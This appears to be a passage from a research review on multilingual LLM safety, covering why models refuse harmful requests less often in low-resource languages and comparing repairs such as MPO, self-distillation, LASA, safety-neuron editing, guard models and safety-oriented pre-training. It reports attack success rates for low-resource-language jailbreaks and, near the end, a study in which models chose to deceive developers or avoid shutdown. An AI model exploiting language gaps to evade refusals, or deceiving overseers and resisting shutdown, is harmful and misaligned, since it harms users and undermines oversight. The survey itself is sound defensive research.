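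The workshop paper *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) also uses closely matched prompts. It pairs each of 385 harmful English prompts with a harmless one of the same structure and length, then translates the pairs into 17 other languages. It trains a separate classifier for each language, so the Swahili classifier could pick up a signal of harm even if that signal lay along a different direction from the English one.

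In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the classifiers' AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward, even though the models often complied with harmful requests in these languages. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a sign of harm that is too weak to trigger a refusal. Aziz and colleagues give a similar explanation. In Yoruba and Zulu, however, the classifiers were little better than chance in the late layers of all three models. Guaraní, an indigenous language of South America, had silhouette scores near or below zero throughout.

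Their Swahili result is higher than the 0.79 that Balani and Panda found in the same Qwen model. Part of the signal may lie along directions specific to Swahili, which a classifier trained on English would miss. The Minionese twins may also be easier to tell apart, because each pair swaps a harmful phrase for a harmless one, and a classifier can learn from the difference in vocabulary.

### Where the studies still conflict

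Four measurements bear on Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5 7B.

| Measurement | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused, in Aziz and colleagues | 22.9% | 4.4% |
| AUC with easy harmless prompts, in Balani and Panda | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| AUC with hard harmless prompts, in Balani and Panda | 0.786 | 0.561 |
| English signal kept, in the LoDNA study | −1.1% | −1.2% |

In Swahili, the hidden states contain more information about harm than the model uses. Even with hard prompts, a model with a better threshold could refuse far more than 23% of harmful requests, although it would also refuse many harmless ones. The evidence is stronger for Llama 3.1, because Swahili also kept 27% of the English signal in the LoDNA study's Llama model. The failure to act on this information therefore probably explains much of the Swahili gap. The negative LoDNA figure for Qwen2.5 remains unexplained,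 but the fixed layer is the most likely cause, because two other studies found good separation in that model with easy prompts.

In Amharic, by contrast, the hidden states seem to separate a request for a weapon from a request for a recipe, but not a harmful request from a similar harmless one. This is at best a weak form of recognising harm. A new threshold would catch some blatant requests, but catching subtler ones would require a better representation of the language.

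For Yoruba, the studies disagree even about the same models. Aziz and colleagues could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but Ifebi and colleagues found almost no separation in the late layers of both. The models might represent harm in their middle layers and lose that information before they start to answer, or the separation Aziz and colleagues found might reflect topic rather than harm. Testing the hard prompts in Yoruba at every layer would help decide between these explanations.

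Gemma 2 refuses far more than the other models in rare languages, and adjusting its threshold worked best. But none of these studies has tested Gemma 2's hidden states with hard prompts, so how well it represents harm is less certain than these results suggest. Twi, Hausa, Zulu, Guaraní, Bashkir and Tajik each appear in only one of the studies.

Nearly all the evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest model in these tests is Qwen2.5 14B. Researchers can't run the tests on commercial models whose hidden states they can't access, and large open models cost more to examine. Larger models could give different results. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goal of a request 99.2% of the time in English but only 10.0–48.4% of the time in four lower-resource languages.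 In a sample of their harmless answers in Chinese and Hindi, only 40% were real refusals. For commercial models and models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, real refusals made up 70–91% of harmless answers in every language.

Larger models may therefore recognise harm more often, since they understand more of what people ask in these languages. Yang and colleagues' finding that the signal of harm in Swahili improves with general competence supports this. More of the larger models' remaining failures would then be failures to refuse requests they recognise as harmful. A few dozen examples might reduce those failures, though this is so far a prediction from small models.

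## Repairs made after pre-training

After plain supervised fine-tuning, the Qwen models still failed on roughly half or more of harmful Swahili prompts, so several teams have tried to carry refusal over from English more directly. Some change the training objective. Others work on the layer where the model groups sentences by meaning, rewrite a small set of weights, or leave the model unchanged and check its prompts and answers from outside. The best of these repairs cut failures sharply in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, at least in models that can write those languages. They would probably not do as well in Amharic or Kamba, because each needs something that can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, either in the rare language or in a translation.

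### Copying the English preference for refusing

Multilingual reward-gap optimization (MPO) starts from a measurement. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, took 100 safety-related prompts, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and translated them into five languages. They then computed how strongly a model prefers the refusal:

RG = (1/|y⁺|) · log π(y⁺|x) − (1/|y⁻|) · log π(y⁻|x)

Here y⁺ is the refusal, y⁻ the harmful answer, and |y| the number of tokens in each. Harmful answers tend to be longer, and any long text has a low total probability, so the formula compares averages per token. In English, Llama 3.1 had a gap of 1.58, which makes a typical refusal token about 4.9 times as probable as a typical token of the harmful answer (e^1.58 ≈ 4.9). In Bengali the gap was 0.04, so the two answers were almost equally probable per token.

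The table compares this gap with the attack success rate, which here counts every answer to a harmful prompt except a meaningful refusal.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, gap | Llama 3.1 8B, attack success | Qwen2.5 7B, gap | Qwen2.5 7B, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% | 1.87 | 13% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% | 1.81 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% | 0.78 | 20% |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50% | 0.69 | 21% |
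| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% | 0.14 | 69% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% | 0.20 | 98% |

A smaller gap usually comes with more failures, though Qwen2.5 is an exception in Swahili. It prefers refusals slightly more in Swahili than in Bengali, yet it fails on nearly every Swahili prompt. It often writes irrelevant text in Swahili, which counts as a failure but doesn't affect the gap, because the gap is computed from prewritten answers.

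MPO trains the model to have the same gap in every language as in English. For each prompt it minimizes:

L = (β · RG_language − RG_English)² + ‖h_English − h_original‖²

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model, so it serves as a fixed target. If the pensioner request has a gap of 1.6 in English and 0.1 in Yoruba, with β = 1, the first term is 2.25. It falls to 0.36 when the Yoruba gap reaches 1.0, and to zero at 1.6. DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap, whereas MPO pushes the gap back down if it overshoots the target. For Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, the researchers set β to 1.5, so the target for these models is two thirds of the English gap. The last term keeps the hidden state for the English prompt close to what it was before training.

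Zhao and colleagues trained models with MPO on 700 preference pairs, 100 in each of seven languages. The model wrote the English refusals, and Google Translate produced the versions in other languages. On MultiJail, Llama 3.1's attack success rate fell from 49.5% to 12.4% in Bengali and from 37.8% to 10.8% in Swahili. DPO on the same pairs lowered the Bengali rate to 22.9% but barely changed the Swahili rate, which ended at 37.1%. Gemma 2's Bengali rate started lower and fell only from 20.3% to 16.5%. MPO still outperformed the other methods when the researchers replaced Google Translate with NLLB models of three sizes.

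The method depends on a language in which the model already refuses well. When Zhao and colleagues used the Swahili gap as the target instead of the English one, the attack success rate in Swahili rose to 81.9%. Using the English average of 1.58 as the target for every prompt brought only limited gains, so the differences between prompts seem to matter too.

If the model can't separate harmful Yoruba prompts from harmless ones, MPO will widen the gap as much for a letter warning about the fraud as for the fraud letter itself. Nothing in the objective prevents this, because all the training pairs come from safety-related prompts and the last term protects only English. MultiJail wouldn't reveal the damage, because it contains only harmful prompts. Zhao and colleagues found that average scores for ordinary conversation in the six target languages held steady (4.81 out of 10 before, 4.92 after).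 This makes blanket refusal unlikely, but those conversations contain few requests that resemble harmful ones.

### The model as its own teacher

MPO needs a refusal and a harmful answer in every language it trains on. Qin and colleagues developed a form of self-distillation that needs only the prompts. For a Javanese prompt it works as follows:

1. One copy of the model, the student, receives the Javanese prompt alone.
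2. A frozen copy, the teacher, receives the same prompt, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Javanese.
3. One of the two writes an answer. In the on-policy version this is the student, and in the off-policy version it is the teacher.
4. At every token of that answer, the algorithm compares the probabilities that the two copies give to each possible next token, and adjusts the student towards the teacher.

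The loss is an average over the T tokens of the answer:

L = (1/T) · Σ w_t · KL(p_student ‖ p_teacher)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The weight w_t is the teacher's certainty, from 0 to 1, multiplied by one minus the probability that the student gives to the teacher's most likely token. Suppose the teacher's certainty is 0.9 at the start of a refusal and the student gives that opening token a probability of 10%. The weight is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. On a later word where the teacher is equally certain but the student already predicts the word at 95%, the weight is only 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The algorithm then rescales the weights across the answer. The weighting helped a little, lowering the average attack success rate against Llama 3 8B across ten languages from 3.3% to 2.0%. Even the unweighted version did better than the best rival method, which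 had a rate of 6.1%.

Qin and colleagues estimate that generating answers costs $1,200 for preference methods and nothing for their own. These figures exclude the cost of the prompts, which they took from XSafety, where professionals had proofread the machine translations twice. Anyone starting on Yoruba would first have to pay for translation and proofreading. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that poor prompt translations can weaken the training.

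Training used English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, so the results in Swahili and Javanese show whether the effect spreads to other languages. In Llama 3, the on-policy version cut the rate from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese and from 70% to 4% in Swahili. The general knowledge score across 15 languages stayed at 48.2%, whereas ordinary SFT lowered it to 18%.

Llama 3's general knowledge score depended heavily on the teacher's prompt. It fell to 18.6% when the teacher was given a ready-made refusal instead of the English prompt and the reasoning instruction, and to 30.3% when the teacher was given the English prompt but no instruction to reason. Qwen3's score held steady in every variant. A developer would therefore need to check each new model for this kind of damage, preferably in the rare languages too.

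Self-distillation fails where the teacher can't write the language. Qwen3's teacher reasons safely in English about a Swahili request, then produces Swahili that makes no sense, and the student learns to imitate it. This is why most of Qwen3's remaining failures in Swahili are invalid answers. The teacher's refusals also have to be clear. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a related experiment in which researchers trained multilingual models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, this made the models up to 16.6 percentage points easier to break because of the teacher's ambiguous refusals.

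The teacher can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones because it receives them in English. The student has to make the same distinction from the Yoruba prompt alone. If its hidden states for the fraud letter and the warning letter are the same, it has to treat both the same way, however good the teacher is. A student trained mostly on harmful prompts would probably refuse both.

### Tying refusal to the layer where meanings meet

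Yang and colleagues' method, LASA, uses the middle layers, where translations of a question cluster together. The researchers first choose a single layer. At each layer, they compute a silhouette score for how well hidden states group by question and another for how well they group by language, then choose the layer where the question score exceeds the language score by the most. This was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. Across seven models, the chosen layer was between 44% and 68% of the way through.

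Next, they freeze the model and train a small classifier on the hidden states at that layer. The classifier has less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model, and it gives each prompt x a single number z that should be high for harmful prompts. Finally, they train the model to answer using both x and z. They use a version of KTO, which needs no preference pairs, and mix ordinary requests with the harmful ones so the model also learns when to help.

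All the training examples are in English, Chinese and Korean. The researchers also tested KTO without the classifier, so the effect of z is fairly clear. The table gives attack success rates on MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench.

| Model and language | Test | Before | KTO alone | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | MultiJail | 46% | 19% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | HarmBench | 58% | 25% | 16% |
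| Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | MultiJail | 39% | 9% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | HarmBench | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Swahili | MultiJail | 56% | 57% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Swahili | HarmBench | 86% | 73% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Bengali | MultiJail | 27% | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Bengali | HarmBench | 52% | 28% | 16% |

LASA's largest gain was for Qwen2.5 in Swahili, where KTO alone had almost no effect. Qwen's middle layers evidently contained usable information about harm that ordinary preference training in other languages had not connected to refusal. But for Llama in Bengali, KTO alone had already produced most of the improvement, and LASA did slightly worse than KTO on HarmBench.

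The choice of layer for the classifier matters more than the choice of training method. With the classifier on the last layer, Llama's average rate was 8.0%, worse than the 4.4% for KTO alone. Replacing KTO with SFT or with ORPO, another preference method, moved the averages by about a point, although Qwen2.5's Swahili rate ranged from 15.5% to 28.5% depending on the method. The average over all languages stayed near 4% in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

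LASA is attractive for rare languages because it needs no data in them. But it relies more explicitly on separability than the other methods, since the whole design depends on one classifier's judgement of harm. In the training languages that judgement is nearly always right, so the model presumably learns to follow it. It would still follow it in Amharic, where Balani and Panda's English-trained classifier could barely distinguish harmful prompts from alarming but harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues adjust their classifier's threshold with 64 examples from the target language, but LASA has no such step.

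Yang and colleagues restricted their study to prompts that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. When they tried prompts whose harmful meaning takes several steps to infer, LASA failed on 11% and ORPO on 4%. LASA could well fail in the same way on a fraudulent letter that never mentions fraud.

### Changing a few weights

Another group of repairs is based on the assumption that a small set of neurons is responsible for most of a model's refusals. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) look for "safety neurons", whose activity differs strongly between harmful and harmless prompts. Amplifying the English safety neurons made models safer in several languages, but some benefited more than others. The researchers link this to how many safety neurons the languages share. Common languages share many with one another, while rare languages share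 fewer with English or with each other.

Their repair rewrites the weights that feed these neurons, so that a harmful prompt in a rare language activates them as its English version would. The change Δ minimizes:

‖X_rare · Δ − D‖² + γ · ‖X_safe · Δ‖² + λ · ‖Δ‖²

- **X_rare**: the inputs to the neurons for harmful prompts in the rare language.
- **D**: how far the neurons' activity on those prompts falls short of their activity in English.
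- **X_safe**: the inputs for harmless prompts, on which the change should have no effect.
- **γ and λ**: how heavily to penalize side effects on harmless prompts and large changes to the weights.

The solution comes from a single calculation, with no training run:

Δ = (X_rareᵀX_rare + γ · X_safeᵀX_safe + λI)⁻¹ · X_rareᵀD

Liang and colleagues then keep only the few strongest directions of this change, because they have few example prompts and many weights. They report much lower attack success rates in rare languages for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with negligible losses in general reasoning.

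Under the formula, the repair requires larger weight changes when harmful and harmless requests are harder to separate. For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, which are (2, 1) for the Yoruba fraud request, and its activity is 4 below its English level. If a harmless request produces (2, 0), adding (0, 4) to the weights raises the activity by 4 for the fraud request without changing it for the harmless one. If the harmless request instead produces (2, 0.9), the same result requires a change of (−18, 40), which is about 11 times as large, and the λ term discourages changes of that size. If the inputs are identical, no weight change can affect the two requests differently. With γ = 1 and λ close to zero, the best compromise raises the activity by 2 for both, which only half repairs the fraud request and makes the harmless one look more dangerous.

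In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) train the chosen neurons instead of solving for them. They switch off neurons in the attention layers one at a time and measure how much the model's output changes. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if it ranks in the top 3% for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. They identify these neurons separately in English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. They then fine-tune only the English safety neurons, under 0.6% of the model's parameters, on 802 harmful prompts with refusals and their translations.

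In their results, the safety neurons that other languages share with English account for only part of the refusals, although they argue that those languages rely strictly on these neurons. Switching off the shared neurons raised the average attack success rate outside English from 22.1% to 34.0% in Qwen3 8B, and from 35.1% to 40.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, where switching off random neurons already gave 36.5%. Switching off each language's full set of safety neurons raised the average, which in this case included English, by 33 points in Qwen and 36 in Llama. Xie and colleagues found that their shared neurons accounted for around 90% of the effect, but they looked in the feed-forward layers instead, which may explain the disagreement.

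Xie and colleagues also based a repair on their finding, limiting LoRA training to the outputs of the neurons that all six of their languages share. In their tests on MultiJail, this lowered Llama 3.1's Bengali rate from 66% to 11%, and the English-anchored method of Zhang and colleagues lowered it to 10%. In Gemma 2, the rate fell from 19% to 5% with the first method and to 4% with the second.

Both teams identify safety neurons by comparing harmful prompts with safe or ordinary ones. The neurons might therefore respond to topic or vocabulary rather than harm, the same problem that makes easy test prompts misleading. In a language where the model barely distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, a search for safety neurons would return little but noise.

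### Guard models and translation

A guard model avoids the chat model's weaknesses by classifying the text separately, and the developer can block whatever it flags. Because a guard doesn't have to write replies, it can protect users even in a language it would write badly.

Guards trained mainly on English don't work well in other languages. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, SEALGuard, a guard for Southeast Asian languages, improved the rate of successful defences by 48% over Meta's LlamaGuard. CultureGuard, whose nine languages include Hindi and Thai, also beat guards trained on translated English data. But SEALGuard used 266,000 prompts and CultureGuard used 386,000 examples, and nobody has that much safety data in Kamba. ConsistentGuard needed only 1,000 examples because it learns to reason about each case before deciding. This approach looks more promising for small languages.

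The other option is to translate the text into English and give it to an English guard. Bell and colleagues (2025, cited in Lemofouet and colleagues) found that this detected toxic text better than multilingual classifiers did in most low-resource languages. It probably works because the translation system only has to translate, which it learns from paired sentences, while the guard makes the difficult judgement about harm in English. For the same reason, it is the only repair here that still works if the chat model's hidden states don't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in Yoruba, provided the translation preserves the difference.

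Translation sometimes loses the harmful intent of a prompt. If the software renders "tricks a pensioner" as "asks a pensioner", the guard classifies the request as harmless and lets it through. The chat model then receives the original Yoruba, and may interpret it more accurately than the translation software did. A developer could give the chat model the translated prompt instead, so that it and the guard work from the same text, but this would expose every ordinary user to translation errors. Liang and colleagues raise the same concern about lost intent and add that translation slows every reply.

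*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* used the same grader to judge answers in the original language and in translation. The two verdicts differed for more than a quarter of Igbo answers. Either verdict could be the wrong one, but a guard this inconsistent would not be very reliable.

False alarms can matter more than missed harmful requests because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service gets 100,000 requests in Hausa, of which 100 are harmful, and its guard flags 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. The guard will stop 90 harmful requests and 4,995 harmless ones. If translation hides the harm in 15 of the 100, the guard will stop about 77 harmful requests and the same 4,995 harmless ones.

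### How the repairs compare

The table shows MultiJail results. An asterisk marks a language the researchers used to build the repair. The last column gives average scores on translated versions of a broad multiple-choice exam. Each study averaged over a different set of languages.

| Tested by | Model | Repair | Swahili | Bengali | Javanese | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | MPO | 38% → 11%* | 50% → 12%* | – | 45.4 → 44.7 |
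| Zhao and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | MPO | 15% → 8%* | 20% → 17%* | – | 56.0 → 55.9 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | MPO | 46% → 28% | 39% → 14% | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | LASA | 46% → 8% | 39% → 5% | – | 48.5 → 50.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | MPO | 56% → 46% | 27% → 16% | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | LASA | 56% → 13% | 27% → 5% | – | 48.8 → 58.3 |
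| Qin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | MPO | 70% → 15% | 14% → 22%* | 39% → 22% | 48.2 → 47.9 |
| Qin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Self-distillation, on-policy | 70% → 4% | 14% → 2%* | 39% → 5% | 48.2 → 48.2 |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | MPO | 95% → 72% | 22% → 11%* | 20% → 23% | 64.7 → 64.8 |
| Qin and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Self-distillation, on-policy | 95% → 68% | 22% → 4%* | 20% → 17% | 64.7 → 66.8 |
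| Xie and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons shared with English | – | 66% → 10%* | – | – |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons shared by six languages | – | 66% → 11%* | – | – |

Only rows from the same study are comparable. Llama 3.1 starts at 39%, 50% or 66% in Bengali depending on who tested it, although the prompts are the same. Each team also found that its own method did best or close to best. When Yang's and Qin's teams re-tested MPO, it did worse than in the original study, perhaps partly because they left Swahili out of the training data. In Qin and colleagues' test, it made Llama 3 less safe in Bengali, even though Bengali was a training language. LASA and self-distillation may be similarly sensitive when other teams test them.

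The exam scores show little damage, but Qwen2.5's gain of 9.5 points after LASA is suspiciously large, since safety training has no obvious way to teach a model that much. The corresponding English scores are 65, 67.5 and 70, all multiples of 2.5, which suggests that Yang and colleagues used rather few questions.

None of these columns measures unnecessary refusals. For the classifier that Aziz and colleagues calibrated, refusals of easy harmless prompts rose by about 3 points. Without similar figures for the other repairs, it is hard to say how much of their improvement comes from recognising harm and how much from refusing more prompts of every kind.

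### Whether three languages can stand for the rest

Swahili, Bengali and Javanese appear in these tests largely because MultiJail includes them. Bengali's share of Common Crawl is large enough to make it a medium-resource language. A model can probably draw on Indonesian when it handles Javanese, because the two are closely related and Indonesian has more pages in Common Crawl than Arabic does. Yoruba and Amharic have no relative with as much text as Indonesian.

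This leaves Swahili as the only demanding test of the three. The repairs work very well in models that can write Swahili, such as Llama 3, but in Qwen3 most harmful prompts still don't get a usable refusal after the best repair.

Languages with less text than Swahili are probably harder still, because Yang and colleagues' classifier is less accurate the weaker a model is in a language overall. In Amharic, Balani and Panda's classifier did barely better than chance on hard prompts. A repair that depends on that signal might still block a blatant request for a weapon, but it would block nearly as many people asking how to avoid a fraud as people planning one.

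MPO, self-distillation and the weight-based methods all use prompts in the languages they train on. These prompts are usually translated, and for most of the world's 7,000 languages no translation system is good enough to produce them. LASA can work without prompts in a language, but only if pre-training has already placed that language in the shared space.

Researchers could test much of this now, because the Minionese pairs, which match each harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same structure, already exist in Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní. Running a repaired model on these pairs would show how often it refuses harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones.

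## Putting safety and rare languages into pre-training

The repairs described so far are applied after pre-training, and they help least in languages the base model learned poorly. Two proposals would change pre-training instead. The first adds text in rare languages such as Yoruba, so that the model understands them better before developers train it to refuse harmful requests. The second adds text that reflects the values a developer wants the model to learn, such as a web page about fraud rewritten to explain the harm fraud does.

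A developer may need to add both safety data and rare-language text to pre-training. People often confuse the two because both aim at a safer base model. But ordinary Yoruba web pages contain scams and hardly any refusals, and a billion tokens of carefully written English safety data teach a model no Yoruba.

### More text in the rare language

To add a language, developers usually continue pre-training an existing model, which means resuming next-token prediction on new text. Tibetan is a useful case because one project covers every stage from continued pre-training to safety data. *TFD* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents the Tibetan Foundation Dataset, which has an 11-billion-token corpus for pre-training, about 43,000 instruction examples, 38,000 safety examples and 49,000 preference examples.

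Sun-Shine 1.0 is Llama 3.1 8B trained for three passes over the corpus, fine-tuned on the instruction and safety examples, and then trained with DPO. It translated Chinese into Tibetan better than GPT-4o, scoring 42.2 against 38.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

They tested Sun-Shine's safety with 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Tibetan. *TLUE* (2025), which introduced the test, found that most general models scored below the 36.7% expected from guessing, and that the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 58.5%. Sun-Shine did especially well on questions about illegal activities, offensiveness, bias and mental health.

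This isn't good evidence that more Tibetan text makes a model safer. A model can pick the responsible answer from a list and still write a fraudulent letter when asked. The test's seven categories also match the safety training examples almost one for one. Huang and colleagues credit the safety data directly for the best scores, but they didn't test a version with the corpus and without that data.

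Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the corpus may not account for most of the improvement in Tibetan. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on 76 million tokens of Tibetan examples without training it on the corpus, and its average translation score rose from 2.7 to about 16 out of 100.

The 2025 survey *Tibetan Language and AI* describes a separate corpus that researchers used to continue pre-training Qwen2.5. The project stopped at pre-training, and its substantial gains on Tibetan benchmarks were in language ability.

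Evidence from other languages is no more conclusive. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open multilingual Swiss models, gives harm scores in 12 languages, where lower is better. For crimes and illegal activities, Bengali scored 40.8 against 39.1 for English in one set of results, and 46.1 against 42.5 in another. The gaps are small, but none of the 12 languages is as rare as Yoruba, and scores for one model family can't show what its extra text contributed. In the ALMA comparison, extra multilingual pre-training left the gap between rare and common languages unchanged.

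Adding a language to a model can also weaken its existing safety training. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a new language can make it less safe even when all the data is harmless. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, likewise report that models fine-tuned on instructions in low-resource languages tend to be less safe than those fine-tuned in high-resource languages. They reduce the damage without further training by transplanting layers from a model with English safety training. Without this method, a developer who adds Yoruba should probably start from the base model and repeat the safety training afterwards.

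### How much text there is, and who wrote it

Eleven billion tokens of Tibetan contain less text than eleven billion tokens of English. The corpus takes up 18 GB, or about 1.6 bytes per token. A Tibetan character takes three bytes, so if the text is uncompressed, the average token covers about half a character, compared with about four characters for an English token. The corpus also consists of 123 million separate pieces that average around 50 characters each. Pieces this short can teach a model vocabulary and grammar, but not how a long text is organized.

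The corpus's compilers also favoured traditional Tibetan grammar and kept contemporary influence to a minimum. On a translation exam, Sun-Shine scored 63 and 61 out of 100 on the two exam papers that emphasize older Tibetan, compared with 59 and 56 for DeepSeek-R1. On the two modern papers, it scored 44 and 42, compared with 67 and 66 for DeepSeek-R1. Someone who asks a chatbot for a fraudulent letter will presumably write in modern Tibetan, so the corpus may help least with harmful requests.

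Developers who run out of real text can translate some from English. Huang and colleagues did this for their instruction and safety examples, using both Google Translate and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Tibetan experts approved only 11.5% of Google's drafts and 28.7% of Claude's. After one round of human correction, approval reached 82%. After a second round it reached 100%, though the experts had the final say on every item, so this was bound to happen. (The paper describes the original safety prompts as English in one place and Mandarin in another. Either way, the list of harms came from outside Tibetan.)

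The whole project took seven people nearly three years. Nobody could check a pre-training corpus in the same way. One person working full-time would need 170 years, or 340,000 hours, to read its 123 million pieces once at ten seconds each. A developer who translated billions of English tokens into Tibetan would have to use most of them unchecked. If the translations were no better than Claude's drafts, the experts would have rejected more than two thirds of the text the model learned from.

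Synthetic text has a similar problem. To build a set of 40,121 Tibetan reasoning examples, Huang and colleagues had Claude write questions, DeepSeek-R1 answer them and Gemini 1.5 Flash grade the results. People then checked what was left. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the models' biases may remain. The method is also circular, because it needs models that already write good Tibetan.

### Rewriting Arabic web pages

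The second proposal changes what the text teaches. Liang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs*, call it native alignment. (They are a different team from the one behind sparse weight editing.) They prepared Arabic web text in four steps:

1. They removed duplicates.
2. GPT-4 rewrote 10,000 samples. Its instructions were to correct grammar and formatting, delete advertising and junk, remove illegal or culturally offensive content, and preserve as much knowledge as possible.
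3. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen1.5-4B-Chat, on these pairs of original and rewritten text.
4. The small model rewrote 10 billion tokens.

Rewriting might turn a forum post offering a letter that tricks pensioners into a neutral description of the trick, or remove the post entirely. The researchers estimate that 10 billion tokens of original text yield about 8.6 billion rewritten tokens.

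The rewriting was fairly mild and left most of what an automatic moderation tool had detected in place. On 8,000 samples, the tool's average scores, which were low to begin with, fell by 17% for violence, 21% for harassment, 27% for hate and 32% for sexual content.

Liang and colleagues then continued pre-training Llama 3 on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text in several languages, followed by the rewritten Arabic. On AraTrust, an Arabic test of truthfulness, ethics and safety, the 70B model's score rose from 60.5 to 63.4 and the 8B model's from 55.0 to 55.9.

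They also compared native alignment with DPO, using the 8B model. The table averages scores from two knowledge exams and two versions of a test of Arab culture and values.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Knowledge | Culture | All four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40.7 | 56.3 | 48.5 |
| SFT and DPO | 39.2 | 60.8 | 50.0 |
| Native alignment and SFT | 41.4 | 66.8 | 54.1 |
| Native alignment, SFT and DPO | 39.3 | 67.1 | 53.2 |

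Native alignment beat DPO by 6 points on culture, but Liang and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair because the two methods used very different amounts of data. The natively aligned model had also trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text that the other model never received, so some of its lead may have nothing to do with alignment. Liang and colleagues regard the methods as complementary, since a developer can use both at different stages, although adding DPO to native alignment slightly lowered the average score in this experiment. None of the four tests measures refusal.

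A smaller experiment in the same paper is more useful. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 12 billion tokens of either original or rewritten text, then fine-tuned both versions on the same 50,000 instruction examples. They used GPT-4 to compare the two versions' answers to 700 provocative Arabic prompts. The version trained on rewritten text was less harmful and more helpful. A third version, trained on the original text and then the rewritten text, did better still, though it also had more training.

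So rewriting helped even with the amount of text held constant. It is less clear that the values in the text caused the improvement, because most of the rewriting instructions were about tidying. When the team rewrote English pages in the same way for a tiny Qwen model, its score on a general knowledge exam rose from 27.7 with the original pages to 30.7, which looks like the effect of cleaner text.

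Arabic is not a rare language by crawl share or Joshi class. Liang and colleagues argue that their method suits languages with so little text that developers can't spare pages. This is sensible, but the method needs one model that can rewrite the language well and a small, cheap one that can learn to do the same. If Tibetan experts rejected 71% of Claude's translations, a model with 4 billion parameters is unlikely to improve Tibetan prose.

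### Safety data in English pre-training

Researchers have since tested safety-oriented pre-training more thoroughly in English. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of them. They rewrote moderately harmful pages to explain the risks, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses, or into essays on why the behaviour is wrong. In the last version, they also inserted a warning marker into harmful text. As this model writes, a search procedure discards the continuations most likely to produce that marker.

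All the models then had ordinary safety training, after which they complied with almost no harmful requests. The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models again, on harmless maths problems.

| Pre-training text | Attack success rate after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
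| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning markers and search | 8.4% |

Removing every harmful page made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues got the same result with a similar set-up. Their base models were least safe when they trained on safe pages throughout, and safest when the rewritten pages and refusals started 20% or 60% of the way through pre-training.

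Two of these findings could matter a great deal for rare languages, if they hold there. Teaching a model Hausa is also harmless further training, so safety that survives training on maths problems might also survive training on Hausa. Sam and colleagues also found that when safety data was introduced earlier, a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text more cleanly in the model's hidden states, which could help in Amharic, where weak separation limits the repairs.

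*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied the AI's own conduct instead of its refusals. Models with 6.9 billion parameters were given scenarios with two options, one of them bad, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45% of the time. Adding synthetic stories and articles about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text, cut this to 9%. Filtering out most discussion of AI cut it only to 31%.

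None of these three studies tested a rare language. All their training text was English, and one of Maini's two page-scoring models is built on an English text model. Commercial developers seem to be adopting milder versions of the idea. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data from the pre-training text, adding safety training afterwards, and plans for more specific filters for individual harms.

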